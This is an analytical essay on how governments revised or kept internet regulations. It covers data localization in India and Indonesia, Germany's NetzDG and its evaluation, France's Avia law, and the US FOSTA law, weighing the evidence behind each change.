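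The Reserve Bank of India explained the order in June 2019, after companies had repeatedly asked what it meant. Its *Storage of Payment System Data* (2019) let a company process a payment abroad if it deleted the foreign copy and brought the data back to India within one business day or 24 hours, whichever came first. A payment network could therefore still approve a purchase through its global system, but could not keep an archive of Indian purchases abroad.

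In 2021 the Reserve Bank barred three companies that had not complied from signing up new customers in India: American Express and Diners Club from 1 May, and Mastercard, which had about a third of the market, from 22 July. Existing cards kept working. The bank lifted the ban on Diners Club that November. It lifted Mastercard's in June 2022, citing "satisfactory compliance" (Reserve Bank of India, 2022), and American Express's in August. Mastercard had been unable to sign up new customers for eleven months, and the bank had not changed the order.

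### Five versions of a rule for personal data

India's Supreme Court held in 2017 that privacy is a fundamental right, and the government asked a committee led by a retired judge, B. N. Srikrishna, to draft a data protection law. The draft, released in July 2018, required every company to keep a copy of all personal data on a server in India. It also let the government name categories of "critical" data that companies could process only in India, but it did not say what made data critical. Two members of the committee dissented from the localization rules.

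The committee wanted Indian police to be able to get evidence. It also worried about undersea cables and foreign surveillance, and hoped that local data would help build an Indian AI industry. Companies objected to the cost of storing everything twice. NASSCOM, the association of India's software industry, also worried that other countries would copy India, which would hurt its members because they make their money handling those countries' data.

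The bill that reached Parliament in December 2019 dropped the copy requirement for ordinary personal data, as The Diplomat's *The Retreat of the Data Localization Brigade* recounts. Sensitive data, such as health and financial records, still had to stay in India, though a company could send a copy abroad under certain conditions. The bill also kept the 2018 rule on critical data. Malviya and Singh (2025), in *Cross-Border Data Transfers and Data Localization Mandate under the Data Protection Regime*, say that the 2019 bill kept the strict rules of 2018, but this is true only for critical data.

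The government withdrew the bill in August 2022 and that November published a much shorter draft, which allowed transfers only to countries on a list the government would draw up. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, passed in August 2023, instead allows transfers to any country the government has not barred. In November 2025, the ministry issued rules under the Act that restored the government's power to impose localization requirements on the largest data handlers.

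Suppose a company in Singapore offers online medical consultations to patients in India and stores all its records in Singapore. It holds the patients' addresses, which are ordinary personal data, and their diagnoses, which are sensitive. The Indian government has not declared health records critical. The table shows what each version would have required.

| Version | Patients' addresses | Patients' diagnoses |
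|---|---|---|
| 2018 draft | A copy in India; another in Singapore on approved terms, with consent | The same, with explicit consent |
| 2019 bill | Free to leave India | Stored in India; a copy in Singapore with explicit consent and an approved contract or an official finding that Singapore protects data adequately |
| 2022 draft | Could go to Singapore only if the government had approved Singapore | The same |
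| 2023 Act | Can go to Singapore unless the government bars it | The same |
| 2025 rules | As under the Act, unless the government designates the company and lists this kind of data, in which case none may leave India | The same |

The 2022 draft might have been stricter for this company than the 2019 bill, even though it dropped the local storage requirement. The 2019 bill did not restrict transfers of addresses, but under the 2022 draft the company could not have sent even an address to Singapore until officials approved the country. Under the 2023 Act, the company can keep sending data there unless officials restrict it.

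Under the 2025 rules, the restriction depends on the company and the type of data, not on where the data is going. It applies to a "significant data fiduciary", a company that the government designates based on factors such as the volume or sensitivity of the data it handles. A government committee must first recommend which data to restrict. The Singapore company would then have to keep that data, and the traffic data about its movement, inside India, whereas even the 2018 draft would have let it keep a second copy in Singapore.

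Malviya and Singh, two law students who studied the January 2025 draft of these rules, call the power regressive. They object that companies cannot predict whether the government will designate them or which data it will list, and that a ban does little for security if it ignores how safe the destination is. They also think India should keep some sensitive data at home, out of reach of foreign governments. Their objection about unpredictability seems to me the stronger one, but because a committee must first make a recommendation, localization is at least no longer the default for everyone.

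The Singapore company has not yet had to follow any of the five versions. Sharma reports in *The $1 trillion digital ambition hits its regulatory clock* that the main duties under the Act and its rules begin on 13 May 2027. Until then, the company falls under rules from 2011, which Tampi summarises in *Data localisation is not a binary question*. Under these rules, it may send diagnoses abroad if the recipient protects them to the Indian standard and either the patient consents or a contract requires the transfer. The firm that processes the patients' card payments has had to store its payment data in India since October 2018.

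### Withdrawing a draft

Withdrawing a bill before it becomes law is the cheapest way to correct it, because no firm has yet built a data centre to comply. But when India withdrew its 2019 bill, it dropped the proposed data protection regulator and rights for individuals along with the localization rules. Nearly nine years will have passed between the first draft of India's data protection law and the date when its main duties apply.

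A government that withdraws a draft also need not say what was wrong with it. The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, told members of Parliament that a joint committee had proposed 81 amendments and that the government would prepare a comprehensive new framework. He did not mention localization. The committee had wanted more of it, including a requirement that foreign companies bring back to India copies of the sensitive and critical data they already held. Officials told reporters that the bill would have burdened start-ups, which may explain why the next draft was milder. But nobody put on record that mandatory local storage had been a mistake, so the ministry could bring it back three years later without having to argue against its own earlier reasoning.

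### Indonesia's rule and the firms that ignored it

Indonesia's Government Regulation 82 of 2012 required operators of electronic systems "for public services" to put a data centre and a disaster recovery centre in Indonesia. Its stated aims were law enforcement and sovereignty over citizens' data. Operators had five years to comply, until October 2017.

The regulation left it unclear which private companies provided a public service. Banks seemed likely to qualify, but lawyers disagreed about online shops and social networks. Many foreign companies waited and kept using servers in Singapore or further away. The deadline passed without notable penalties, although the regulation allowed for warnings, fines and suspension.

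By 2018 the communications ministry was saying that the rule treated all data alike when only some of it was strategic, and that the state needed access to data more than it needed the servers to be in the country. A draft amendment sorted data into strategic, high-risk and low-risk classes and required only strategic data to stay in Indonesia. Indonesian cloud companies and internet providers jointly protested the draft in November 2018. Some local firms had invested in data centres expecting the rule to bring them customers, so the rule had helped create the opposition to changing it.

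Indonesia's Regulation 71 of October 2019 dropped the distinction between classes of data and set different rules for public and private operators instead. Public bodies, and firms that run systems for them, must keep data in Indonesia unless the necessary storage technology is unavailable there. Private companies may store data abroad if they give Indonesian regulators and police effective access to it. Banking kept its own rules, and DLA Piper's *Data Protection in Indonesia* reports that banks still need their regulator's approval to use data centres abroad for customer data.

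The new text is easier to apply. In 2012 the Singapore company could not have been sure whether its consultations counted as a public service. Since 2019 it has needed servers in Indonesia only if it runs a system for a public body, such as a state hospital. The ministry has also enforced the new rules. In July 2022 it blocked PayPal, Yahoo and the games store Steam for failing to register under a related regulation, which also requires private operators to give officials access to data. Human rights groups consider those access powers far too broad, so users gained less from the change than companies did.

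### What localization costs and what it achieves

In 2014, Matthias Bauer and three colleagues at ECIPE, a Brussels think tank that favours free trade, made the best-known estimate of the costs of data localization. They used an index of regulation to estimate how much restrictions on data reduce productivity in industries that rely on it, then put those losses into a standard model of world trade. They estimated that the rules each government had proposed or adopted would lower GDP by 0.1 per cent in India and 0.5 per cent in Indonesia. If localization applied across the whole economy, the losses would be 0.8 and 0.7 per cent.

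These figures come from a simulation, and the rules it modelled included privacy duties as well as storage requirements. ECIPE's core funding came from a Swedish foundation that promotes free enterprise. The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, used its own model in 2021 to estimate that localization in Indonesia, Brazil and South Africa would eliminate 59 to 68 per cent of the gains from connected devices such as smart meters. The estimate covers only one industry's expected gains, and the GSMA's members sell the connections these devices use. The businesses that answered the OECD questionnaire had a similar commercial interest.

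All three sources suggest that localization raises costs, which is likely if companies must duplicate servers, but none compares costs before and after a rule took effect. The Reserve Bank's order would suit such a study well because it has a clear start date and applies to a few large companies whose spending the bank's auditors could examine.

The case for localization is strongest where a regulator supervises the firm directly. Payment companies must open their books to the Reserve Bank anyway, and a local copy saves it from asking a foreign office for records. The case is weaker for police access to private messages, because American law generally forbids American companies to give the contents of messages to a foreign government without a special agreement, wherever the server is. India has long complained that requests through official treaty channels take many months. Keeping a copy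 of the messages in India might still make it easier for Indian courts to put pressure on the company.

A ransomware attack in Indonesia showed that storing data within the country does not by itself keep it safe. In June 2024 the attack hit a national data centre in Surabaya and disrupted more than 200 public bodies, including immigration services at airports. Officials admitted that most of the data there had no backup. Foreign servers can be hacked too, but in this case the weakness was relying on one local site without copies.

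The sovereignty argument has better evidence, from Russia. After American sanctions disrupted some Russian banks' cards in 2014, Moscow made the card networks route domestic payments through a national system. When Visa and Mastercard left in March 2022, cards issued by Russian banks kept working inside the country. A government that fears sanctions can reasonably want the same protection. But that protection comes from processing payments domestically, and India's order requires only that payment data be stored there.

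### Evidence, trade pressure or non-compliance

*The Diplomat*'s account puts most weight on lobbying. Facebook and Google executives travelled to Delhi to argue against localization, and the US commerce secretary, Wilbur Ross, raised the issue repeatedly in trade talks. American officials reportedly considered limiting skilled-worker visas for countries that required localization, and President Trump criticised the practice publicly in June 2019. Six months later, the Indian bill no longer required a copy of all personal data to be kept in India.

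The payment order is a problem for this explanation. American companies and officials pushed at least as hard against it, and the Reserve Bank gave way only on temporary processing abroad. The 2025 rules are also a problem, because India restored its localization power while the United States was charging tariffs of up to 50 per cent on Indian goods.

The pattern fits better with who would have paid for localization. The 2018 draft would have raised costs for every Indian start-up that rented foreign cloud services and exposed the outsourcing industry to possible retaliation. The payment order fell mainly on a few foreign card networks. Large Indian firms such as Reliance and the payment company PhonePe favoured localization because they could afford local servers. The 2025 power again applies only to the biggest data handlers. American pressure probably mattered most where Indian businesses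 wanted the same thing.

India never brought a localization rule for personal data into force, so neither evidence about how the rule worked nor non-compliance with it can explain the government's retreat. Non-compliance with the localization rule for payments led to bans. Critics predicted the costs of localizing personal data, and their predictions may have persuaded officials, but the government published no analysis of them.

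Non-compliance probably mattered more in Indonesia than in India. The ministry drafted its revision within a year of a deadline that many firms had missed, and said the reason was the rule's breadth. This comes closer to regulatory learning than anything in the Indian case. The United States was also pressing Indonesia through a review of its tariff preferences, which began in April 2018 and ended a year after Regulation 71 with the preferences still in place. ECIPE's estimate had been available since 2014 and had not led to any change by itself.

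Vietnam and China softened their rules in two other ways. Vietnam narrowed its plan so that a foreign company would have to store data locally only after its service had been used to break the law and the company had refused to cooperate. China kept its localization laws, but in March 2024 it exempted routine transfers such as hotel bookings and staff records from official review. It also raised the number of people whose non-sensitive data a company can export without a security assessment from 100,000 to a million.

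### What changed in 2026

India made no major change to its localization rules. India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026) describes an order on data audits and on consent for children and people with disabilities.

Indonesia changed its rules more than India did. Its Personal Data Protection Law of 2022 lets companies send personal data to countries with equivalent protection, under adequate safeguards, or with the person's consent. The procedure went unexplained for nearly four years, until Regulation 33, signed on 16 July, set it out. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners' *PDP Law Updates* (2026) explains that a data protection authority will list the approved countries, issue standard contract clauses and approve the internal rules of multinational groups. Companies will be able to rely on consent only for one-off transfers that affect a limited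 number of people.

The Star's *New rules likely to unlock cross-border data flows* (2026) reported that the authority did not exist when copies of the regulation began to circulate in late August. Sanctions, including fines of up to 2 per cent of annual revenue, become possible on 16 January 2027. If there is still no authority by then, the Singapore company will have no list, no standard clauses and nobody to approve its internal rules, and it could not rely on consent for records it sends home every day. Companies could then face something close to localization even though nobody had decided to impose it, but there might also be no authority to fine them.

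Transfers of personal data from Indonesia to the United States depend on a trade agreement. In July 2025 Indonesia accepted an American tariff of 19 per cent, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). In the agreement signed on 19 February 2026, it promised to recognise the United States as a country that protects data adequately. In *Indonesia's PDP Law Updates*, Rajah & Tann Asia doubts that a trade agreement can replace the assessment that Indonesian law requires. The agreement contains a promise made under trade pressure, before any official study of American privacy law.

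Under the text in WTI's *Indonesia* (2026), the agreement takes effect 90 days after both governments confirm they have finished their domestic procedures. Indonesia had not done so by the time of DFDL's *US Indonesia Trade Deal*. DFDL's article adds that a US court ruling has since undermined the legal basis for the 32 per cent tariff that Indonesia had tried to avoid. On 7 October, Antara News' *Indonesia eyes stronger US trade ties through reciprocal trade deal* (2026) still called the agreement "proposed".

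A day earlier the House of Representatives had passed the One Data law, which sets common standards for data held by every level of government, down to the villages. *RUU Satu Data Indonesia Disahkan, Atur Transfer Data ke Luar Negeri* (Faisol, 2026) reports that sending closed data outside Indonesia now requires the House's approval. Indonesia thus tightened control over the state's data in the same year that it promised to let its citizens' data flow to the United States.

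## Germany's Network Enforcement Act and its built-in evaluation

India dropped most of its localization rule and later restored part of it without publishing an analysis of either decision. The German government, by contrast, undertook to evaluate its Network Enforcement Act (Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz, or NetzDG) within three years. The law, which the German parliament, the Bundestag, passed in June 2017, set deadlines for social networks to remove criminal posts.

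### What the law required

Germany passed the law after voluntary promises by the platforms had failed. In 2015 Facebook, Google and Twitter told the justice ministry that they would check most reported posts within 24 hours and delete the illegal ones. In 2016 and early 2017 the youth protection body jugendschutz.net tested them by reporting illegal posts as an ordinary user would. YouTube deleted 90 per cent of the posts, Facebook 39 per cent and Twitter 1 per cent, according to the federal government's evaluation report (Bundesregierung, 2020). When jugendschutz.net reported the same posts under its own name, the platforms removed nearly all of them.

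The NetzDG covered commercial platforms on which users can share any kind of content. It excluded messaging services, specialised networks and sites that publish their own journalism, and its main duties applied only to networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. The law regulated how networks handled complaints about posts that fell under a list of existing offences in the criminal code, such as incitement to hatred, insult and defamation. It created no new speech offences.

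A network had to delete a "manifestly unlawful" post, or block it in Germany, within 24 hours of a complaint. It normally had seven days for other unlawful posts, but could take longer if the decision depended on facts it had to check or it referred the case to an approved self-regulation body. It also had to give the complainant and the author its reasons. Any network that received more than 100 complaints a year had to publish a report on them every six months. The Federal Office of Justice, which enforced the law, could fine a company up to 50 million euros.

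### The objection before the vote

Press freedom groups, the internet industry and many lawyers predicted overblocking. A network risked a fine if it left criminal posts up, but the law set no penalty for deleting lawful ones. Whether a remark counts as an insult often depends on context that a moderator cannot see, and the critics doubted that a company facing a fine would look for it. David Kaye, then the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression, raised similar concerns with the German government weeks before the vote.

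The Bundestag acted on some of this. It made the seven-day limit a general rule instead of a strict deadline and let networks refer hard cases to a self-regulation body. Guidelines from March 2018 then limited fines for unremoved posts to cases of "systemic failure", so a network would not be fined for one wrong decision. These changes weakened the incentive to overblock, but networks still had no legal reason to keep a doubtful post.

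### What the evaluators had to work with

The promise to evaluate the law appeared in the explanatory notes to the bill, not in the Act, so it was weaker than a review clause. Under the notes, the evaluation was to cover whether the law had changed how networks handled complaints, what it cost, whether it had side effects and whether it was workable, but not whether Germans now encountered less hatred online.

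The justice ministry commissioned a legal study from Martin Eifert, a law professor in Berlin. *Evaluation des NetzDG* (Eifert, von Landenberg-Roberg and colleagues, 2020) drew on the networks' published reports, court decisions, press coverage and questionnaires sent to eight network companies. Google, SoundCloud and the petition site Change.org answered, Facebook sent a short statement, and Twitter, TikTok, Reddit and Pinterest did not reply. The government combined the study with the Federal Office of Justice's experience and a cost survey in its own report, which it sent to the Bundestag on 9 September 2020, three weeks before the deadline.

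The Federal Statistical Office put the law's cost to business at 20.4 million euros. The government had estimated 29 million, and the industry association Bitkom had forecast 530 million. Large networks already had complaint systems, so the law added less work than the industry had feared.

The evaluators could also measure speed. Of the posts that networks removed in the second half of 2019, about 88 per cent came down within 24 hours and only 0.7 per cent after more than seven days. The German government took this as a sign that the deadlines were workable. But networks seldom used the extra time the law allowed for difficult cases. In that half-year, Twitter counted 2,502 complaints where illegality depended on disputed facts, and it asked the post's author for a comment in 137 of them. Eifert and colleagues suggested that a hearing might become compulsory for posts that were not manifestly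 unlawful.

Nobody could measure whether the networks' decisions were right. Their reports contained totals but not the posts, so an outsider could not check whether a deleted comment had been criminal. The networks had published no comparable figures before the law, so there was also no baseline. Even the line between clear and unclear cases was uncertain. One company told Eifert's team that 95 per cent of the posts reported to it were manifestly unlawful, and another said 8.69 per cent.

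Eifert and colleagues concluded that, without a full review of content, the belief in systematic overblocking was mere speculation. The government went further in its report and said there were no indications of overblocking. Its main argument was that networks had removed only about 20 per cent of the reported posts, so they had not simply accepted complaints without scrutiny.

That argument is weak because the same removal rate can result from very different numbers of mistakes. Suppose users report 1,000 posts and the network deletes 200, a removal rate of 20 per cent. If 200 of the 1,000 were criminal, the network may have made no mistakes. If only 50 were, it deleted at least 150 lawful posts.

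The government would have learned more from a test like Rishabh Dara's in India, in which he sent platforms flawed notices to see whether they complied. It had a contractor that could have run one. From January 2019, this data firm checked the networks' complaint forms, submitted sample complaints about different offences and recorded whether the networks replied. The government's description of the job does not include sending complaints about lawful posts.

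### Facebook's two complaint forms

The figures were also flawed because of how networks counted complaints. In the second half of 2019, Twitter reported complaints under the NetzDG about 843,527 posts, YouTube about 277,478, and Facebook, the best-known of the three, about 4,274.

Facebook gave users two ways to complain about a post. They could click on the post and report it for breaking Facebook's own terms, known as its community standards, or they could use a separate NetzDG form, which the Federal Office of Justice found too hidden and too complicated. Facebook counted only complaints made through the NetzDG form. If a user reported a death threat with the ordinary button, Facebook left the complaint out of its report and did not apply the law's deadlines or its duty to give reasons. Twitter and YouTube had built the NetzDG option into their ordinary complaint systems, which probably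 explains most of the gap in reported complaints.

Even a complaint on the right form did not usually lead to a decision under German law. Most networks first checked the post against their own terms and deleted it worldwide if it broke them. They considered the criminal code only if the post passed that check. Facebook first published separate figures on the two kinds of deletion for the second half of 2020. The Bundesregierung's *Praktischer Regulierungseffekt des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes*, an April 2021 answer to questions from opposition members, reports that Facebook deleted 1,122 posts under its own terms and 154 under the NetzDG.

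On YouTube, the share of removals based on the NetzDG fell from 27.7 per cent in early 2018 to 2.5 per cent in late 2020. YouTube may have widened its own rules or applied them more strictly, and the figures do not show which.

Eifert and colleagues explained why Facebook could defend how it counted complaints. The Act did not define a complaint about unlawful content, and they knew of no court ruling on the point. The Federal Office of Justice held that a complaint counted if it concerned a criminal post, unless the user could easily see that the chosen form led to a different kind of check. In July 2019 it fined Facebook two million euros for an incomplete report. By the end of June 2020 the office had opened 1,462 proceedings, and only this one had ended in a fine.

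### The independent study

*Das NetzDG in der praktischen Anwendung*, a March 2021 study by Liesching, Funke and colleagues, reached a different conclusion about overblocking. Marc Liesching, a media law professor in Leipzig, led the work, which nobody had commissioned. The team examined Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, set out criteria for recognising overblocking and found signs of it. It also found that the law seemed to have no significant direct effect, because the networks removed far more posts under their own terms.

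Those two findings are hard to reconcile, because a law that had little effect cannot have caused much overblocking. Both can be true only if the law worked indirectly, by leading networks to widen their terms or apply them more harshly so that they seldom had to decide questions of German criminal law.

Much of the disagreement between the government and Liesching's team comes from what each counted as overblocking. In its 2020 report, the government did not treat a deletion under a network's own terms as overblocking in itself, because a private company may ban some lawful speech. German appeal courts were still divided on how far that freedom went. In July 2021 the Federal Court of Justice, the highest civil court, held that Facebook could ban some lawful posts but had to inform the author of a deletion and allow a reply. Liesching's team counted these deletions because a network that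 removed lawful posts out of fear of the law would do so under its own terms. I think their approach is better for judging the law's side effects, but it needs an estimate of what the networks would have deleted without the NetzDG, which neither study had.

### Online hatred and hate crime

The economists Raphaela Andres and Olga Slivko (2021) tried to supply the missing comparison, using tweets about migration by followers of far-right parties in Germany and in Austria, where the NetzDG did not apply. They scored the tweets for hostility with software and compared how the scores changed in the two countries after the law took effect. The German scores fell by about two percentage points relative to the Austrian ones, or 6 to 11 per cent of the average.

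Austria is a natural control because it shares a language with Germany and has a similar far-right party. But that party, the FPÖ, joined the Austrian government in December 2017, two weeks before the German complaint rules began to apply in full, which may have changed its followers' tone. The software also measured how hostile tweets were, not whether they were illegal. The law's supporters hoped for a fall in the score, but critics would also expect one if networks were deleting rude but lawful tweets.

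In a paper first circulated in 2022, Rafael Jiménez Durán, Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied offline violence by comparing German towns by how many residents followed the far-right party AfD on Facebook. If online hatred fed attacks, towns with many followers should have benefited most from the law. They found that anti-refugee hate crime fell by 1 per cent more for each standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of far-right social media use. In a town two standard deviations above the average, attacks would therefore have fallen by about 2 per cent more than in an average town, other things being equal. This effect is too small to notice in any one town, and the estimate assumes that nothing else changed differently in AfD strongholds at that time.

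The crime study has an advantage over the Twitter study because its counts of attacks would include any attacks caused by posts on other services. An article in *JUSTICE*, the journal of an association of Jewish lawyers, argues that incitement moved to services such as Telegram and the Russian network VK, which the NetzDG's main duties did not reach. A study of Twitter would miss such a move and overstate the law's benefit.

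### What the 2021 amendments answered

The Bundestag changed the law through two Acts. The first, passed in June 2020 to combat right-wing extremism and hate crime, defined a complaint broadly and required networks to report certain serious offences to the federal police. President Frank-Walter Steinmeier delayed signing it because he had constitutional doubts about its rules on police access to customer data, and it took effect only in April 2021. The second, the Act amending the NetzDG, passed in May 2021 and took effect that June.

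Officials had drafted most of these changes before the evaluation appeared. Two groups that campaign against online hate, ichbinhier and HateAid (2020), commented on a ministry draft dated 15 January 2020. The government notified the EU of the bill in April. Eifert and colleagues dated the foreword to the book version of their study May 2020, and the Bundestag held a hearing on the bill on 17 June (*Protokoll der 98. Sitzung*, 2020). When the government published its evaluation three months later, it could present the pending bill as the answer to several of the faults it reported.

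The dates do not prove that the ministry ignored the evidence, since it had commissioned Eifert's evaluation and may have known the results early. It also had the networks' reports and the Facebook case. The table lists each change with the evidence for it.

| Change | Evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Broad definition of a complaint | The Facebook case of 2019. Eifert and colleagues wanted clarity too, but preferred to go by the form the user chose, if both forms were equally easy to find |
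| Complaint form easy to use and reachable from the post | Checks by the Federal Office of Justice, and criticism from lawyers and campaign groups |
| Reports must show whether a post fell under the network's terms or the criminal code | The two-stage checks, which Eifert and colleagues described |
| Appeals for authors and complainants | Few authors were heard before a decision, but the government had found no overblocking |
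| Voluntary arbitration | None on how many users wanted it |
| Data access for researchers | The evaluators' inability to judge removals |
| Reports to the police | Prosecutors' complaints that networks seldom answered their requests, though these called for a different remedy |

The appeals procedure responded most directly to the old objection. The German Federal Government's *Draft Act amending the Network Enforcement Act* (2020) gave an author or a complainant two weeks to ask for a review. Someone who had not made the first decision had to carry out the review and give reasons. The draft covered only decisions on NetzDG complaints, so it would have missed most deletions. The Bundestag extended the right to posts that networks removed under their own terms, which made the amendment much more useful.

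Parliament also strengthened researchers' access to data. The government's draft only required networks to report whether they had given researchers access. Experts at the June 2020 hearing asked for more, and the final Act gave researchers a right to request data. This is the clearest case of regulatory learning in the amendments, because the evaluation had failed for lack of such data.

Arbitration is harder to explain by evidence. The German Federal Government justified it by noting, correctly, that there was no simple way to settle disputes out of court. But networks could refuse to take part, and the record of the one existing outside body, a self-regulation body, gave little reason to expect many cases. The justice office had recognised that body in January 2020, after a process that everyone involved found long, and by June it had published three decisions.

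The duty to report posts to the police came from a different debate. The government announced it in October 2019, three weeks after a gunman attacked a synagogue in Halle. Prosecutors had told Eifert's team that networks answered only 5 to 10 per cent of their requests for information, while several networks claimed to answer more than half. Eifert and colleagues proposed a legal duty to answer such requests. The new duty instead required networks to send posts to the police without being asked, along with data that could identify the author.

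### The conflict with EU law

Eifert's brief did not cover whether the NetzDG was compatible with EU law. Most legal scholars who had written on the question thought it was not. Under the E-Commerce Directive, an online service is subject mainly to the law of the country where it is established, which for Facebook and Google was Ireland. Another member state may restrict "a given" service for reasons such as public order, but it must normally ask the home state to act first and notify the Commission. Germany argued that the directive left room for national duties of care and that the exception would in any case cover the NetzDG.

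Google and Meta challenged the police-reporting duty before it began to apply in February 2022. On 1 March, the Administrative Court in Cologne decided in interim proceedings that they did not have to comply, because the legislature had not consulted the EU country where the companies are established and the conditions for skipping that step in urgent cases were not met.

The justice ministry did not appeal, according to the Bundesregierung's *Stand des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes und Digital Services Acts* (2022). The Federal Office of Justice said it would respect the court's view for other networks too. No network had connected to the police system Germany had set up to receive the reports.

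In November 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held in a case about a similar Austrian law that a member state may use the exception against a particular service, but not to impose general duties on a whole category of services from other member states. The same reasoning applied to the NetzDG's main duties for networks based in Ireland.

By then the EU had replaced the national rules with the Digital Services Act, which has its own complaint procedures and duty to report suspected serious crimes. A German law that took effect in May 2024 repealed most of the NetzDG, although the evaluation had called for only minor changes.

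### France's Avia law

France passed a stricter version in May 2020 but never got to use it. The law, named after its sponsor, the member of parliament Laetitia Avia, would have given platforms 24 hours to remove manifestly illegal hateful or sexual content after a user's complaint. They would have had one hour to remove terrorist content and child sexual abuse material after a notice from the authorities.

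The Constitutional Council, which can review French laws before they take effect, struck down both deadlines on 18 June 2020, the day after the German hearing. It objected that the authorities alone would decide what fell under the one-hour rule, and that a platform could not get a judge's ruling within the hour. Under the 24-hour rule, platforms would have had to judge complicated offences quickly and without a court, and they could have been fined 250,000 euros for each post they failed to remove. The Council concluded that this could only encourage platforms to delete posts whether or not they were manifestly illegal.

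The NetzDG had the same 24-hour limit as France's Avia law, but with protections that the French law lacked. It allowed seven days for unclear cases, let networks refer them to an outside body and, in practice, reserved fines for systemic failure. Germany's experience therefore cannot show what the Avia law would have done. But the Constitutional Council did not need deletion figures, because it could infer the incentive to delete from the law's penalties.

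France could learn from its failure how to draft the rule. Its parliament applied part of that lesson in July 2021, when it passed temporary duties on how platforms handle complaints, with no fixed deadline for each post. The failure gave no evidence of how French platforms would have behaved under the law, or whether the one-hour limit would have kept terrorist videos from spreading.

In more than six years of applying the NetzDG, Germany learned a good deal about costs, complaint forms and counting methods, but not how many of the deleted posts were lawful. Independent lawyers could have checked this by reading a random sample of the deleted posts, which the law required networks to keep for ten weeks as evidence for prosecutors. However, the law gave the evaluators no right to request a sample.

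## The American law on sex-trafficking content, criticised but not revised

The US Congress has not amended its 2018 law against online sex trafficking, although the law led sites to remove lawful content and prosecutors rarely used it. India, Indonesia and Germany all changed rules that critics had attacked, but studying only such cases would suggest that governments usually correct their rules.

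### What Section 230 protects and what FOSTA removed

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 is the main American safe harbour for users' content other than copyright infringements. Courts may not treat a website as the publisher of what its users post, so a person defamed by a Facebook user can sue the user but not Facebook. Unlike the European and Indian safe harbours, Section 230 does not require a host to act on a valid notice, so a site generally keeps its protection even if it knows about an unlawful post. But the section has never protected sites from prosecution for federal crimes.

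American law defines sex trafficking as commercial sex that involves force, fraud or coercion, or anyone under 18. Victims have been able to sue for damages since 2003. Some sued publishers of classified ads, alleging that the publishers had helped their traffickers. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, recounted in *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. USA* (2023) that these suits failed because Section 230 protected the publishers.

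Congress responded with the Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act, or FOSTA. The House passed it by 388 votes to 25 and the Senate by 97 to 2, and President Trump signed it on 11 April 2018. Under FOSTA, Section 230 no longer blocks a victim's suit or a state prosecution if the site's own conduct breaks the federal trafficking law. The act also made it a federal crime to run a website with the intent to "promote or facilitate" another person's prostitution. The maximum sentence is ten years, or 25 if the operator promotes the prostitution of five or more people or recklessly disregards the site's contribution to trafficking.

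The new crime covers sites used by adults who sell sex by choice, as well as sites used by traffickers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, reported in *Sex Trafficking* (2021) that Justice Department officials said online ads rarely if ever reveal trafficking. A site that wanted to remove only traffickers' ads would therefore struggle to find them, and its safest course would be to remove every ad that might be for sex.

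### The sites that closed or cut services

Two days after the Senate vote, the classified-ads site Craigslist deleted all its personal ads, including the non-sexual categories, and gave FOSTA as the reason. The Erotic Review, where clients rated sex workers, blocked American visitors until December 2019. Cloudflare, which protects websites from attacks, stopped serving Switter, a new social network for sex workers that already had 26,000 profiles.

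Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist whose work had nothing to do with selling sex, lost clients after Craigslist also removed its section for therapeutic services. An advocacy group cancelled an electronic tool that sex workers could have used to report violent clients.

Federal authorities seized Backpage, the largest site for sex ads, on 6 April 2018, five days before Trump signed FOSTA, and charged the people who ran it under older laws on racketeering and money laundering. The seizure and the signing came so close together that GAO could not separate their effects.

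### How often prosecutors used the law

By March 2021 federal prosecutors had brought one case for the aggravated offence, against the owner of the site cityxguide.com. They had charged the basic offence in another case in 2019, but the judge acquitted the defendant of it. Officials told GAO that the law was still new and that the older statutes worked well. Prosecutors had not sought restitution for any victim under the new provision. One person had sued under it for $26 million in damages, and the court had dismissed the case.

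GAO also found that many sites had moved their operations overseas, mainly to Europe. According to a 2019 FBI document, agents had become much less able to find victims and traffickers after the Backpage seizure. Backpage had generally answered legal requests, whereas evidence from abroad could take months or years to obtain. GAO could not distinguish FOSTA's effect from that of the seizure, but Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, in *Warren, Lawmakers Introduce Bill, Send Letter Urging Study* (2024), incorrectly wrote that GAO had confirmed that FOSTA itself made investigations harder.

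The small number of prosecutions is good evidence that the new crime added little to what prosecutors could already do. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the law. GAO counted damages claims only under FOSTA's own provision, but the change to Section 230 also allowed suits under the older trafficking law, and victims brought them against Twitter and Craigslist, among others. The D.C. Circuit noted in 2023 that courts had come to agree that a victim must show the company actually knew of the trafficking, not merely that it should have known.

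### Effects on trafficking and on sex workers

In *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2022) studied the effects of closing Backpage and Craigslist's personal ads. They compared American cities by how heavily people there had used them, since any effect should have been largest where use was heaviest. They found no effect on trafficking or any other outcome they measured, and most advertisers and users had quickly moved to other sites, many of them offshore.

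The law professor Eric Goldman, in *More Evidence that FOSTA Benefited No One*, cites this study as evidence against the law. But the study measures the effects of closing two sites, and the government shut one of them without using FOSTA. A comparison between cities would also miss any effect that was the same everywhere, such as traffickers' fear of a new national law. The trafficking figures came from cases known to law enforcement, so they could have stayed steady while trafficking rose if investigations had become harder.

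An unpublished draft by some of the same researchers offers evidence to the contrary. In *Can Platform Accountability Reduce Sex Trafficking?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues studied prices on a site where clients review sex workers. After the law passed, prices for the youngest group rose by 7 to 17 per cent relative to those for older people. The researchers interpret this as a sign that fewer minors were for sale, since a smaller supply should raise the price.

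However, the site did not let anyone list a person as under 18, so the researchers had to infer who might be a minor from clients' guesses about age, and the lowest bracket was 18 to 24. Prices would also have risen if young adults had left the market, or if richer clients had arrived from The Erotic Review after it blocked Americans. The result is a reason to doubt that FOSTA did nothing for minors, but it does not show how many it protected.

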